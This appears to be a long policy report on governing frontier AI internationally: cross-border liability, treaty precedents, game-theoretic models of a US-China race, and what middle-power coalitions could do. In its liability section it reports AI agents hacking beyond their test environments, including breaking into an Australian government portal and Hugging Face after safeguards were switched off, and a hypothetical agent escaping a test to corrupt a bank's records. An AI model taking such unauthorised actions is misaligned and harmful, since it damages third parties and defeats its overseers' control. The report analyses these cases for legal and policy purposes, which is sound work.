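| Council of Europe convention | April 2027 at the earliest | Public bodies, and companies in part | Weak, with reports and negotiation | Most need an invitation |
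| Certification of states | Probably many years | Trade with members | Strong if large markets join | Help with monitoring, but heavy losses if they fail |
| Macron's condition | Could be quick | Companies that want to sell to participating countries | Strong threat, vague duties | Little influence alone |

The EU's law is the best tool for the next few years because it already exists and carries large fines. Other countries have no say in it, so they also need their own way to shape the rules. WAICO's members plan to coordinate their AI rules, which could help, or could add another set of rules to those in the first table.

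Certification is the most promising long-term option, but an organisation that started by certifying "safe AI" would get stuck because nobody has agreed on the tests. It could start by certifying that a national regulator has specific powers, such as ordering a developer to preserve its records or having a dangerous agent shut down at night or on a public holiday. An auditor can check these powers by reading a law and running an exercise. A state could pass such an audit without revealing anything about its models, and its neighbours would learn whether anyone there could help them in an emergency.

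## Who pays when an AI system causes harm abroad

At the Bridgetown summit in November 2026, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said in answer to a question that a frontier AI laboratory should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, allAfrica reports. She also wanted a cut-off as a condition of sale, but that would not compensate the bank. Britain had rejected a national cut-off in September because dangerous models would remain available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

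Her example is plausible. OpenAI has admitted that its agents broke into a non-public Australian government Medicare portal, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. The signatories of the Paris Declaration agreed that laws should clarify who is responsible when large-scale harm crosses borders, but proposed no rules.

### Where the bank could sue

Suppose an unreleased agent escapes from a test in California and corrupts a bank's account records. The bank spends $5 million restoring them and loses $15 million in business while it is closed.

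The bank could sue in Barbados, where courts, like those in other common-law countries, can usually hear a claim against a foreign company if the damage occurred locally. But if the developer has no assets there, the bank would have to ask a Californian court to enforce the judgment. Californian courts enforce most foreign money judgments, but not if the foreign court lacked jurisdiction by American standards. Those standards usually require the defendant to have deliberately directed some activity at the place where it was sued. A developer whose agent reached Barbados by accident could argue that it had not deliberately directed any activity there.

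The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019, which helps people enforce judgments abroad, would probably not help even if both countries belonged to it. Its main rule for accidents covers only death, injury and damage to physical property, and only if the act that caused the harm took place in the country where the victim sued.

Suing in California would avoid the enforcement problem. American courts also make companies hand over internal documents before trial, and the bank would need those to learn what went wrong. The developer might ask the judge to send the case to Barbados. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, India sued the American parent company, Union Carbide, in New York. The judge sent the case to India, where the company settled for $470 million in 1989. The bank would have a better argument than India had for staying in an American court, because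 the agent escaped in California.

The judge would then have to choose which law to apply. Many courts use the law of the place where the damage occurred, a rule that *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) lists among the obstacles to cross-border AI claims. California's courts instead weigh each place's interest in having its own law applied. Even the place of damage could be disputed if the bank kept its records on rented servers in a third country.

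Barbados could settle some of this in advance. The AI LEAD Act, an American bill, would require foreign developers to name an agent in the United States to receive court papers before offering an AI system there, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Barbados could add a similar requirement to Mottley's conditions of sale and also require developers to consent in advance to the jurisdiction of its courts. If the consent covered all of a developer's models, it would help even when the model that did the damage was never for sale.

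### Proving fault

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI would be liable for the break-in. In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that the law treats an AI agent very differently. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that an employer is liable only if the employee has committed a tort, a wrong for which someone can sue. An AI agent has no legal duties to breach, so the victim would have to show that the people who built or tested it were at fault.

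Under negligence law, the bank would have to prove that the developer didn't take reasonable care and that reasonable care would have prevented the break-in. Before the July breach, OpenAI had switched off safeguards and let the test continue after an alert, which would be good evidence for such a claim. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told eNCA that the first defendant could rely on the lack of precedent, but that later ones would find it harder to call such an accident unforeseeable. Hugging Face's chief executive said in August that the company would not sue for now, so the July breach has not yet led to a court case.

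The bank would also need to show how the agent caused the damage. Anat Lior of Drexel University argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts can sometimes infer fault from the accident itself, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. This is harder after a hack, because the bank must first trace the attack to the developer, and the bank's own weak security may have contributed. Another company that customised the agent, or a customer who gave it the task, might share the blame.

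Even if the bank proved negligence, it might not recover the $15 million in lost business. In 2019 California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a leaking gas storage facility could not sue for lost income under negligence law, because the leak had not damaged their property or injured them.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law on computer crime, would cover more. It can apply to computers abroad, and it counts revenue lost during an interruption of service. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) argues that a company could be liable for recklessness if it ran a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a connection to outside networks. But under the provision the paper cites, the unauthorised access must be intentional, and recklessness is enough only for the damage. OpenAI wanted its agents to attack test machines, not Hugging Face. The paper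 also cites the conviction of Robert Morris, who released a self-replicating program in 1988, but he had designed it to enter other people's computers. No court has yet decided how to judge intent when an AI system chooses the target.

### What product liability law covers

The European Commission's proposed AI liability directive of 2022 would have improved victims' access to information and eased their burden of proof, as *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (2024) describes. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

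The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must show that a product was defective, but they don't have to show that its maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove.

It would not help the bank, even if the bank were in Portugal, because only people can claim, not companies. They can claim only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data that they don't use solely for work. A model that never legally left the laboratory is also not on the market.

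Two American proposals come closer to covering the bank's claim. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a draft of the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. American courts usually presume that a federal law applies only within the United States, so Congress would have to make clear that foreign victims can use these laws.

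### Barbados against the United States

If the bank failed in court, Barbados could bring a claim against the developer's home state. The classic precedent is the Trail Smelter case, in which fumes from a smelter in Trail, Canada, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. Canada paid $350,000 for the early damage, and an arbitration tribunal awarded another $78,000 in 1938. In 1941 the tribunal declared that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. It also set limits on the smelter's emissions.

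A private company owned the smelter, but Canada had agreed in a treaty to pay whatever the tribunal awarded. Without such an agreement, a company's acts do not automatically count as its government's. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for the acts of its own officials and agencies, and of private parties that act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Licensing or taxing a developer does not make the state responsible for the developer's acts. Britain's AI Security Institute, where the July accident happened, is part of the government, so its acts count as Britain's own.

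If the accident happened at a private laboratory, Barbados would have to show that the United States itself had failed in its duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable measures against harm that it knows about or should foresee. After the accidents of 2026, the American government would struggle to claim that it could not foresee an escape. But it could argue that the duty doesn't apply to hacking at all. Britain, for instance, said in 2021 that states had not yet established a specific rule of due diligence in cyberspace.

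The Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm, a separate text, would have states authorise hazardous activities in advance, assess the risks and consult the countries that might be harmed. They cover accidents that are very unlikely but would be disastrous, but they apply only to harm through "physical consequences". An attack that poisoned a town's water would fit this better than one that corrupted bank records.

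In 2006 the Commission added principles on who should bear the loss. Under these principles, states should ensure prompt and adequate compensation, make operators liable without proof of fault, and require them to hold insurance or other financial security. If that does not cover the loss, states should provide further money. They should also give foreign victims the same access to courts as their own citizens. This is close to what Barbados needs, but neither text is a treaty.

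*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) relies on human rights law instead, arguing that a state must address threats to life that arise on its territory, even when the victims are abroad. This duty could support a claim over deaths, but not over a bank's losses. Barbados would also struggle to get its case heard, because the United States ended its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in 1986.

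### Treaties that guarantee payment

States have avoided many of these difficulties in two dangerous industries by deciding in advance who pays.

| | Space Liability Convention (1972) | Paris Convention on nuclear liability (1960, as amended) | Vienna Convention on nuclear liability (1963) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The state that launched the object, even for a private launch | The plant's operator, then public funds | The plant's operator, with state backing if its insurance falls short |
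| Proof of fault | Not needed for damage on the ground | Not needed | Not needed |
| Amount | No cap | At least €1.5 billion in three layers, with the related Brussels convention | States set their own limits, above a minimum |
| Where victims claim | Their government claims through diplomatic channels | Usually the courts of the country where the accident happened | Usually the courts of the country where the accident happened |

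The space treaty had its main test in January 1978, when Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada spent about 14 million Canadian dollars on the search and clean-up and claimed 6 million. It didn't have to prove that anyone had been careless, but it still needed three years of diplomacy before it accepted 3 million in 1981, about a fifth of its costs. The Soviet Union never admitted liability.

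State liability also gives a government a reason to supervise private companies. American law requires space companies to cover possible claims from third parties, up to $500 million per launch, partly because the government would be liable for an accident abroad. A similar treaty for AI would let Barbados claim compensation directly from the US government, which would then want to know if any developers were testing hacking agents without safeguards.

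The nuclear conventions direct all claims to the operator, even if a supplier was at fault. According to Tran, compensation under the Paris system comes first from the operator's insurance, which covers at least €700 million, then from the operator's state, which adds €500 million, and finally from the member states together, which add €300 million. Claims expire after ten years for property damage and thirty for injuries.

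Germany and Austria objected during the drafting that channelling liability to the operator would let other negligent parties escape it. Compensation also depends on which countries join. Until the late 1980s, the Paris and Vienna systems operated independently, so a victim in one had no claim over an accident in the other. The Soviet Union belonged to neither at the time of Chernobyl and paid no compensation to other countries.

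### Insurance and a fund for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) applies the nuclear model to frontier developers. They alone would be liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", without proof of fault and up to a cap, and they would have to carry insurance.

The paper's response to the objection that a liability cap encourages recklessness is that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. If a developer worth $2 billion caused $10 billion of damage, victims would get at most $2 billion under unlimited liability, but $5 billion under a $5 billion cap with full insurance. This argument works only if the cap is well above the developer's own wealth, so a low cap would be a subsidy for the richest developers.

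A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would also make developers liable for catastrophic harm without proof of a defect. But it would make every frontier developer in the chain liable for the whole amount, and they would divide the cost according to how much each contributed. A developer that published a model's weights would remain liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. That would protect countries where someone might misuse the model, but it could lead developers to stop publishing models that poorer countries rely on.

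Critics of strict liability say it is unfair to make developers pay for harm they could not predict, and that it could slow useful work. But someone has to bear the loss, and a developer can at least improve its tests and spread the cost over its customers, which the bank in Barbados cannot do. The opposite approach, which Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes as a "carrot", would give companies immunity in return for audits and transparency. Foreign victims would then lose their claims in exchange for safeguards they did not help choose.

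Insurers may refuse to cover a catastrophe they cannot price. They had the same problem with nuclear power in 1957, when the Price-Anderson Act required American reactor operators to buy private insurance. By Tran's account, this insurance initially covered only $50 million to $65 million, and the government provided further coverage. Private coverage has since grown to $500 million per site, and the operators share the cost of claims above that. AI insurance could start small in the same way, but reactors rarely fail together, while one flawed model could harm thousands of companies at once.

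Tran also warns that government support for AI insurance could leave taxpayers with the losses and companies with the profits. The system for oil tanker spills is one way to avoid this. Shipowners must carry insurance, and if a spill costs more than the owner has to pay, an international fund covers further claims up to a limit. Companies that receive oil by sea, rather than governments, pay for the fund.

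The bank's $20 million loss is too small for most of these plans, which are meant for catastrophes. A no-fault fund would suit it better. COVAX, the international programme that supplied Covid vaccines, ran one for people in 92 poorer countries who suffered serious side effects. A small levy on each dose funded it, and victims didn't have to sue. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) proposed a similar approach for AI, with at least some of the money coming from the industry.

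A levy of 0.1 per cent on $100 billion of AI sales would raise $100 million a year, enough to compensate five such banks. The fund could pay first and then recover the money from the developer, since it could afford lawyers in California more easily than a small bank. It would still depend on the developer's records for evidence that an AI agent had caused the damage.

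## Whether the leading states would join, and whether an agency could act in time

A compensation fund or an accident desk could start without the United States and China, but limits on frontier training could not, because most of that training happens in those two countries. Each country's willingness to accept limits depends on what it expects to gain by racing. The limits would also be of little use if they took effect after the models they were meant to prevent had been built.

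### Why two rivals might both race

Gan puts illustrative numbers on the choice. Each country values survival at 1 and control over advanced AI at 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both do. After subtracting the costs of development, Gan gets these payoffs, with country A's first:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
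| A races | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Whatever B does, A gets more by racing, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

Verification, side payments and fear of disaster can each change the result. The table below shows what a country can expect, before monitoring costs, if its rival keeps the agreement. The verification figures are Gan's, and the last two rows extend the same calculation.

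| What changes | Keeping the agreement | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| A 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A 20 per cent chance, plus a side payment of 1.3 that a cheat loses if caught | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| The chance of catastrophe when one country races is 40 per cent, not 20 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

When inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. If the chance of catching a cheat in time is one in three, a country gains nothing on average by cheating. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three, so a government that feared even one breakout would want much better inspections.

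Side payments, such as access to chips or markets, reduce the amount of verification needed but can't replace it, because a state that cheats undetected keeps both the payment and the lead. Giving a rival chips would also help it catch up faster if it later cheated.

Fear of disaster changes the game more fundamentally. In the last row neither country wants to race alone, so a mutual pause can hold without punishment. Each would still race if it expected the other to, which means they need to reassure each other. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a general condition. Two equal rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma when

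(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Here x is the chance that a careful country finishes first against a hasty one, A and B are the values of finishing first and second, and c is the expected harm to everyone from haste. If x is 0.3, A is 100 and B is 40, haste is worth 12, so a pause can hold only if both governments believe c is greater than 12.

Even a small chance of disaster may be enough for a pause to hold. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, a pause can hold once the chance of disaster passes 10 per cent, if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. If disaster is only as bad as winning is good, the chance has to pass 50 per cent.

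### The assumptions behind these results

These models treat the rivals as equals, which makes agreement look easier than it may be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets one country lead. Suppose the winner takes everything, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the outcome depends closely on who is ahead. By the paper's formula, two equal rivals would both keep a pause if they thought losing control was at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If one country had a 90 per cent chance of winning, it would readily pause, but the follower would do so only if it thought losing control was about 3.7 times as bad as winning is good. A large American lead, such as the one Trump claims, would therefore make China harder to persuade.

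China may also put an unusually high value on winning. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said in September that China blames its "century plus of humiliation" on missing the industrial revolution and does not intend to miss this one, according to Garekar.

The results depend most on how much each government fears losing control of AI. Roussel and colleagues think this fear is growing, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Most of their evidence also predates the change of government in Washington. The new president compares warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, so he probably still sees the situation as a prisoner's dilemma.

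The incentive to cheat also depends on whether a temporary lead is worth having. In one of Gan's simulations, a follower cheats throughout a 36-month pause and overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first. If only the final result counted, the follower would have had little reason to cheat.

Abraham and colleagues also model a race that lasts many rounds. In their model, cooperation is easier while artificial general intelligence seems far off, because both countries still have years of benefits to lose if the agreement collapses. If they are right, an agreement becomes harder to reach the longer countries wait.

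### The record of earlier treaties

| Treaty or body | How long it took to start | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Proposed December 1953, working July 1957 | Missed Iraq's secret programme until 1991; stronger inspections from 1997 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Britain proposed a ban in 1968; in force 1975 | Still has no inspectorate |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Working group set up in 1980; in force April 1997 | Members destroyed all declared stocks by 2023, but Syria kept some back |
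| Montreal Protocol | Framework convention March 1985; limits in force January 1989 | Members have phased out CFCs almost completely |

The IAEA opened less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not take effect until 1970. By then five states had nuclear weapons. Today nine do, fewer than many feared in the 1960s, so the system has probably helped despite some failures.

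North Korea is the worst of those failures. In 1992 inspectors found that its plutonium didn't match its declaration. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The inspectors had done their job, but other states could not agree on a response that worked.

Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. Within a year, Syria had given up the 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared. International investigators later concluded that it had used sarin again in April 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. A great power could protect a state that broke an AI agreement in the same way, and the states most likely to break one are great powers themselves.

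The members of the Biological Weapons Convention later tried to add inspections, negotiating for six years until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect companies' secrets. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026), consensus on new duties under the convention would probably be difficult to reach today.

The Montreal Protocol changed countries' incentives through trade restrictions and a fund for developing countries. China and India joined only after other members had agreed to create the fund in 1990. Cheating could also be detected from abroad, whereas no instrument can detect a secret AI training run across a border. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down and emissions fell.

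### What 224 studies of treaties found

Steven Hoffman and colleagues tested the effects of treaties more systematically in a 2022 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Hoffman explains the method in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. His team searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Only about 82 reported enough detail to combine statistically, according to an interview with his co-author Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. The team analysed 53 treaties and converted the results to a common scale to compare treaties with different goals.

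Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had none that were measurable. Among the latter group, only enforcement, such as fines or expulsion, was linked to better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries did better, and effects were largest soon after signing.

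This suggests that an AI treaty would work poorly if states only had to publish reports. It also supports starting with a small council of just the United States and China, as Scher and colleagues propose for their ban on superintelligence.

But the study is weak evidence about AI. It left out bilateral treaties, so it doesn't cover the US-Soviet arms agreements, the closest precedent for a deal between the United States and China. Governments also choose which treaties to join, and those that accept fines may already intend to comply. The averages obscure the success of the Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty. And researchers can count exports much more easily than wars or accidents that never happened.

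The exception for trade may not carry over to AI either. A country that lowers its tariffs usually gets something back from its partners immediately. A country that stops training frontier models gives up an advantage for safety it may never notice. Adding trade penalties to an AI treaty would strengthen enforcement, but it would not give countries the same incentives as a trade deal.

### Forecasts for AI and the pace of diplomacy

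The most alarming prominent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that campaigns for an international agreement. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at nearly all tasks before 2028.

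If talks began in January 2027 and went as fast as those that created the IAEA, an agency would open in August 2030. At the pace of the chemical weapons treaty, it would open in the 2040s.

The forecast could easily be wrong. It rests mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to, and on METR's guess that AI causes perhaps 80 per cent of that acceleration. According to iFeng's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR's figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old speed under different assumptions, and at the low end there is hardly any acceleration. The group's forecasts also move a lot. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that theirs had barely changed. The group's earlier predictions were too bold. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI was advancing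 at about 65 per cent of the speed they had predicted, an estimate they later raised to about 75 per cent.

Even if the November forecast is two years too early, an agency that took as long to set up as the IAEA would open after AI had replaced human researchers.

Governments could never recover some of what they lose by waiting. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) sorts the possible losses by whether governments could reverse them. A state that refuses inspections can later accept them, but researchers cannot unlearn a more efficient way to train models, and no one can prove that every copy of a dangerous model is gone. A model that took 10,000 chips or more to train can run on a few. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the top of that range, a training run that needs 29,000 chips today would need fewer than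 500 a year from now.

Once set up, an agency would also have to act quickly. In Gan's example, a follower that cheats from the start of a pause needs 12 months to catch up. One that starts cheating two years in needs fewer than six, because it has more chips by then. The nuclear system has been much slower. An opposition group revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant in August 2002, and the Security Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006. An AI agreement could instead let each country restart its own programme as soon as it had evidence of cheating. That would be fast, but a false alarm could end the agreement.

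### Acting after a disaster

Governments can move much faster after a shock. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on AI may become politically possible only in a crisis. There are several precedents:

| Shock | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | The Security Council orders all states to stop the financing of terrorism | 17 days |
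| Sarin attack in Syria, August 2013 | The United States and Russia agree on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons | 24 days |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | States adopt the treaties on notification and assistance | 5 months |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign a partial nuclear test ban | 9 months |

In each case governments had already done some of the work. The Security Council already had the power to bind states, and the chemical weapons inspectors already had a headquarters and trained staff. The IAEA had published guidelines on reporting accidents the year before Chernobyl, and negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958. Governments that want to act quickly after an AI disaster should therefore draft a treaty and train a team beforehand.

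The accidents of July 2026 were evidently not shocking enough to produce a binding agreement, since none had followed by early December. Relying on a bigger accident to produce one is dangerous, because it might come from a model that people can no longer withdraw, and rules written in a panic can be bad. The 2001 order on terrorist financing, for example, did not define terrorism, and some governments used it against their political opponents.

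### What a coalition could do without the United States or China

Some of the governments that want stronger rules control supplies that AI developers need. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) names the Netherlands among those behind the Finnish and Norwegian call. The Dutch company ASML is the key supplier of chip-making machines. Japan, which signed the Paris Declaration, makes other essential equipment, and South Korean companies make most of the memory that AI chips need. Together, the three countries could refuse to supply chip makers that did not register their chips.

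Supply controls work slowly, because existing factories and chips would keep running for years. A threat to cut off supplies would also be hard to carry out against the United States, which supplies key parts of ASML's machines and protects Japan and South Korea militarily. The Netherlands began keeping ASML's best machines out of China in 2019 under American pressure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes using control of the chip supply chain to support an international agency, but its plan gives the United States a leading role.

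For now, rivalry with China is shaping governments' supply chain policy. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*.

A coalition's large markets give it more independent leverage, especially if it includes the EU, whose AI Act already binds American developers. It would have the most control over data centres on its own territory, where it could require registration and inspection without anyone else's permission. But most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, and a developer could avoid the coalition's inspectors by training there.

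Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but that together they can keep some real choice over the technology. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls for Britain to help organise them. Regional groups may move faster. *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance* (2026), from Australia's Lowy Institute, points to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which is adding AI provisions to a binding agreement on digital trade. A member that broke those provisions would risk losing trade benefits, a form of the enforcement that Hoffman's team found useful.

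### Whether starting small locks in weakness

Two earlier treaties show what happens when the most powerful states stay out. The United States, China and Russia never joined the 1997 landmine ban, but its members destroyed more than 55 million of their own mines, and the open trade in landmines almost stopped. The treaty banning nuclear weapons has been in force since 2021, but it has no nuclear-armed members and has not removed any warheads. If a coalition without the leading states set rules on frontier AI training, they would resemble the nuclear ban, because its members do little of that training. Rules on how members' own hospitals, banks and data centres use AI would be more like the landmine ban.

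Even the landmine ban has weakened under pressure from a rival outside it. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, withdrew after it invaded Ukraine. If Chinese or American models gave their users a military advantage, members of an AI coalition might leave for the same reason.

A treaty that starts weak can become strong. About two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and three years later its members agreed to replace its partial limits on CFCs with a complete phase-out. The tobacco convention of 2003 developed more slowly. Its first protocol, on illegal trade, came in 2012 and took effect in 2018, according to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, still has no inspectors after more than fifty years.

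Their rules help explain the difference. The ozone treaty required regular scientific reviews and allowed majority votes on tighter limits, while the members of the biological convention decide by consensus. An AI coalition could set a date for its first vote on binding rules. It could also let the United States and China join later without a veto over rules already in force. But either country might refuse those terms, and the coalition would then have to decide how much to weaken its rules to get that country to join.
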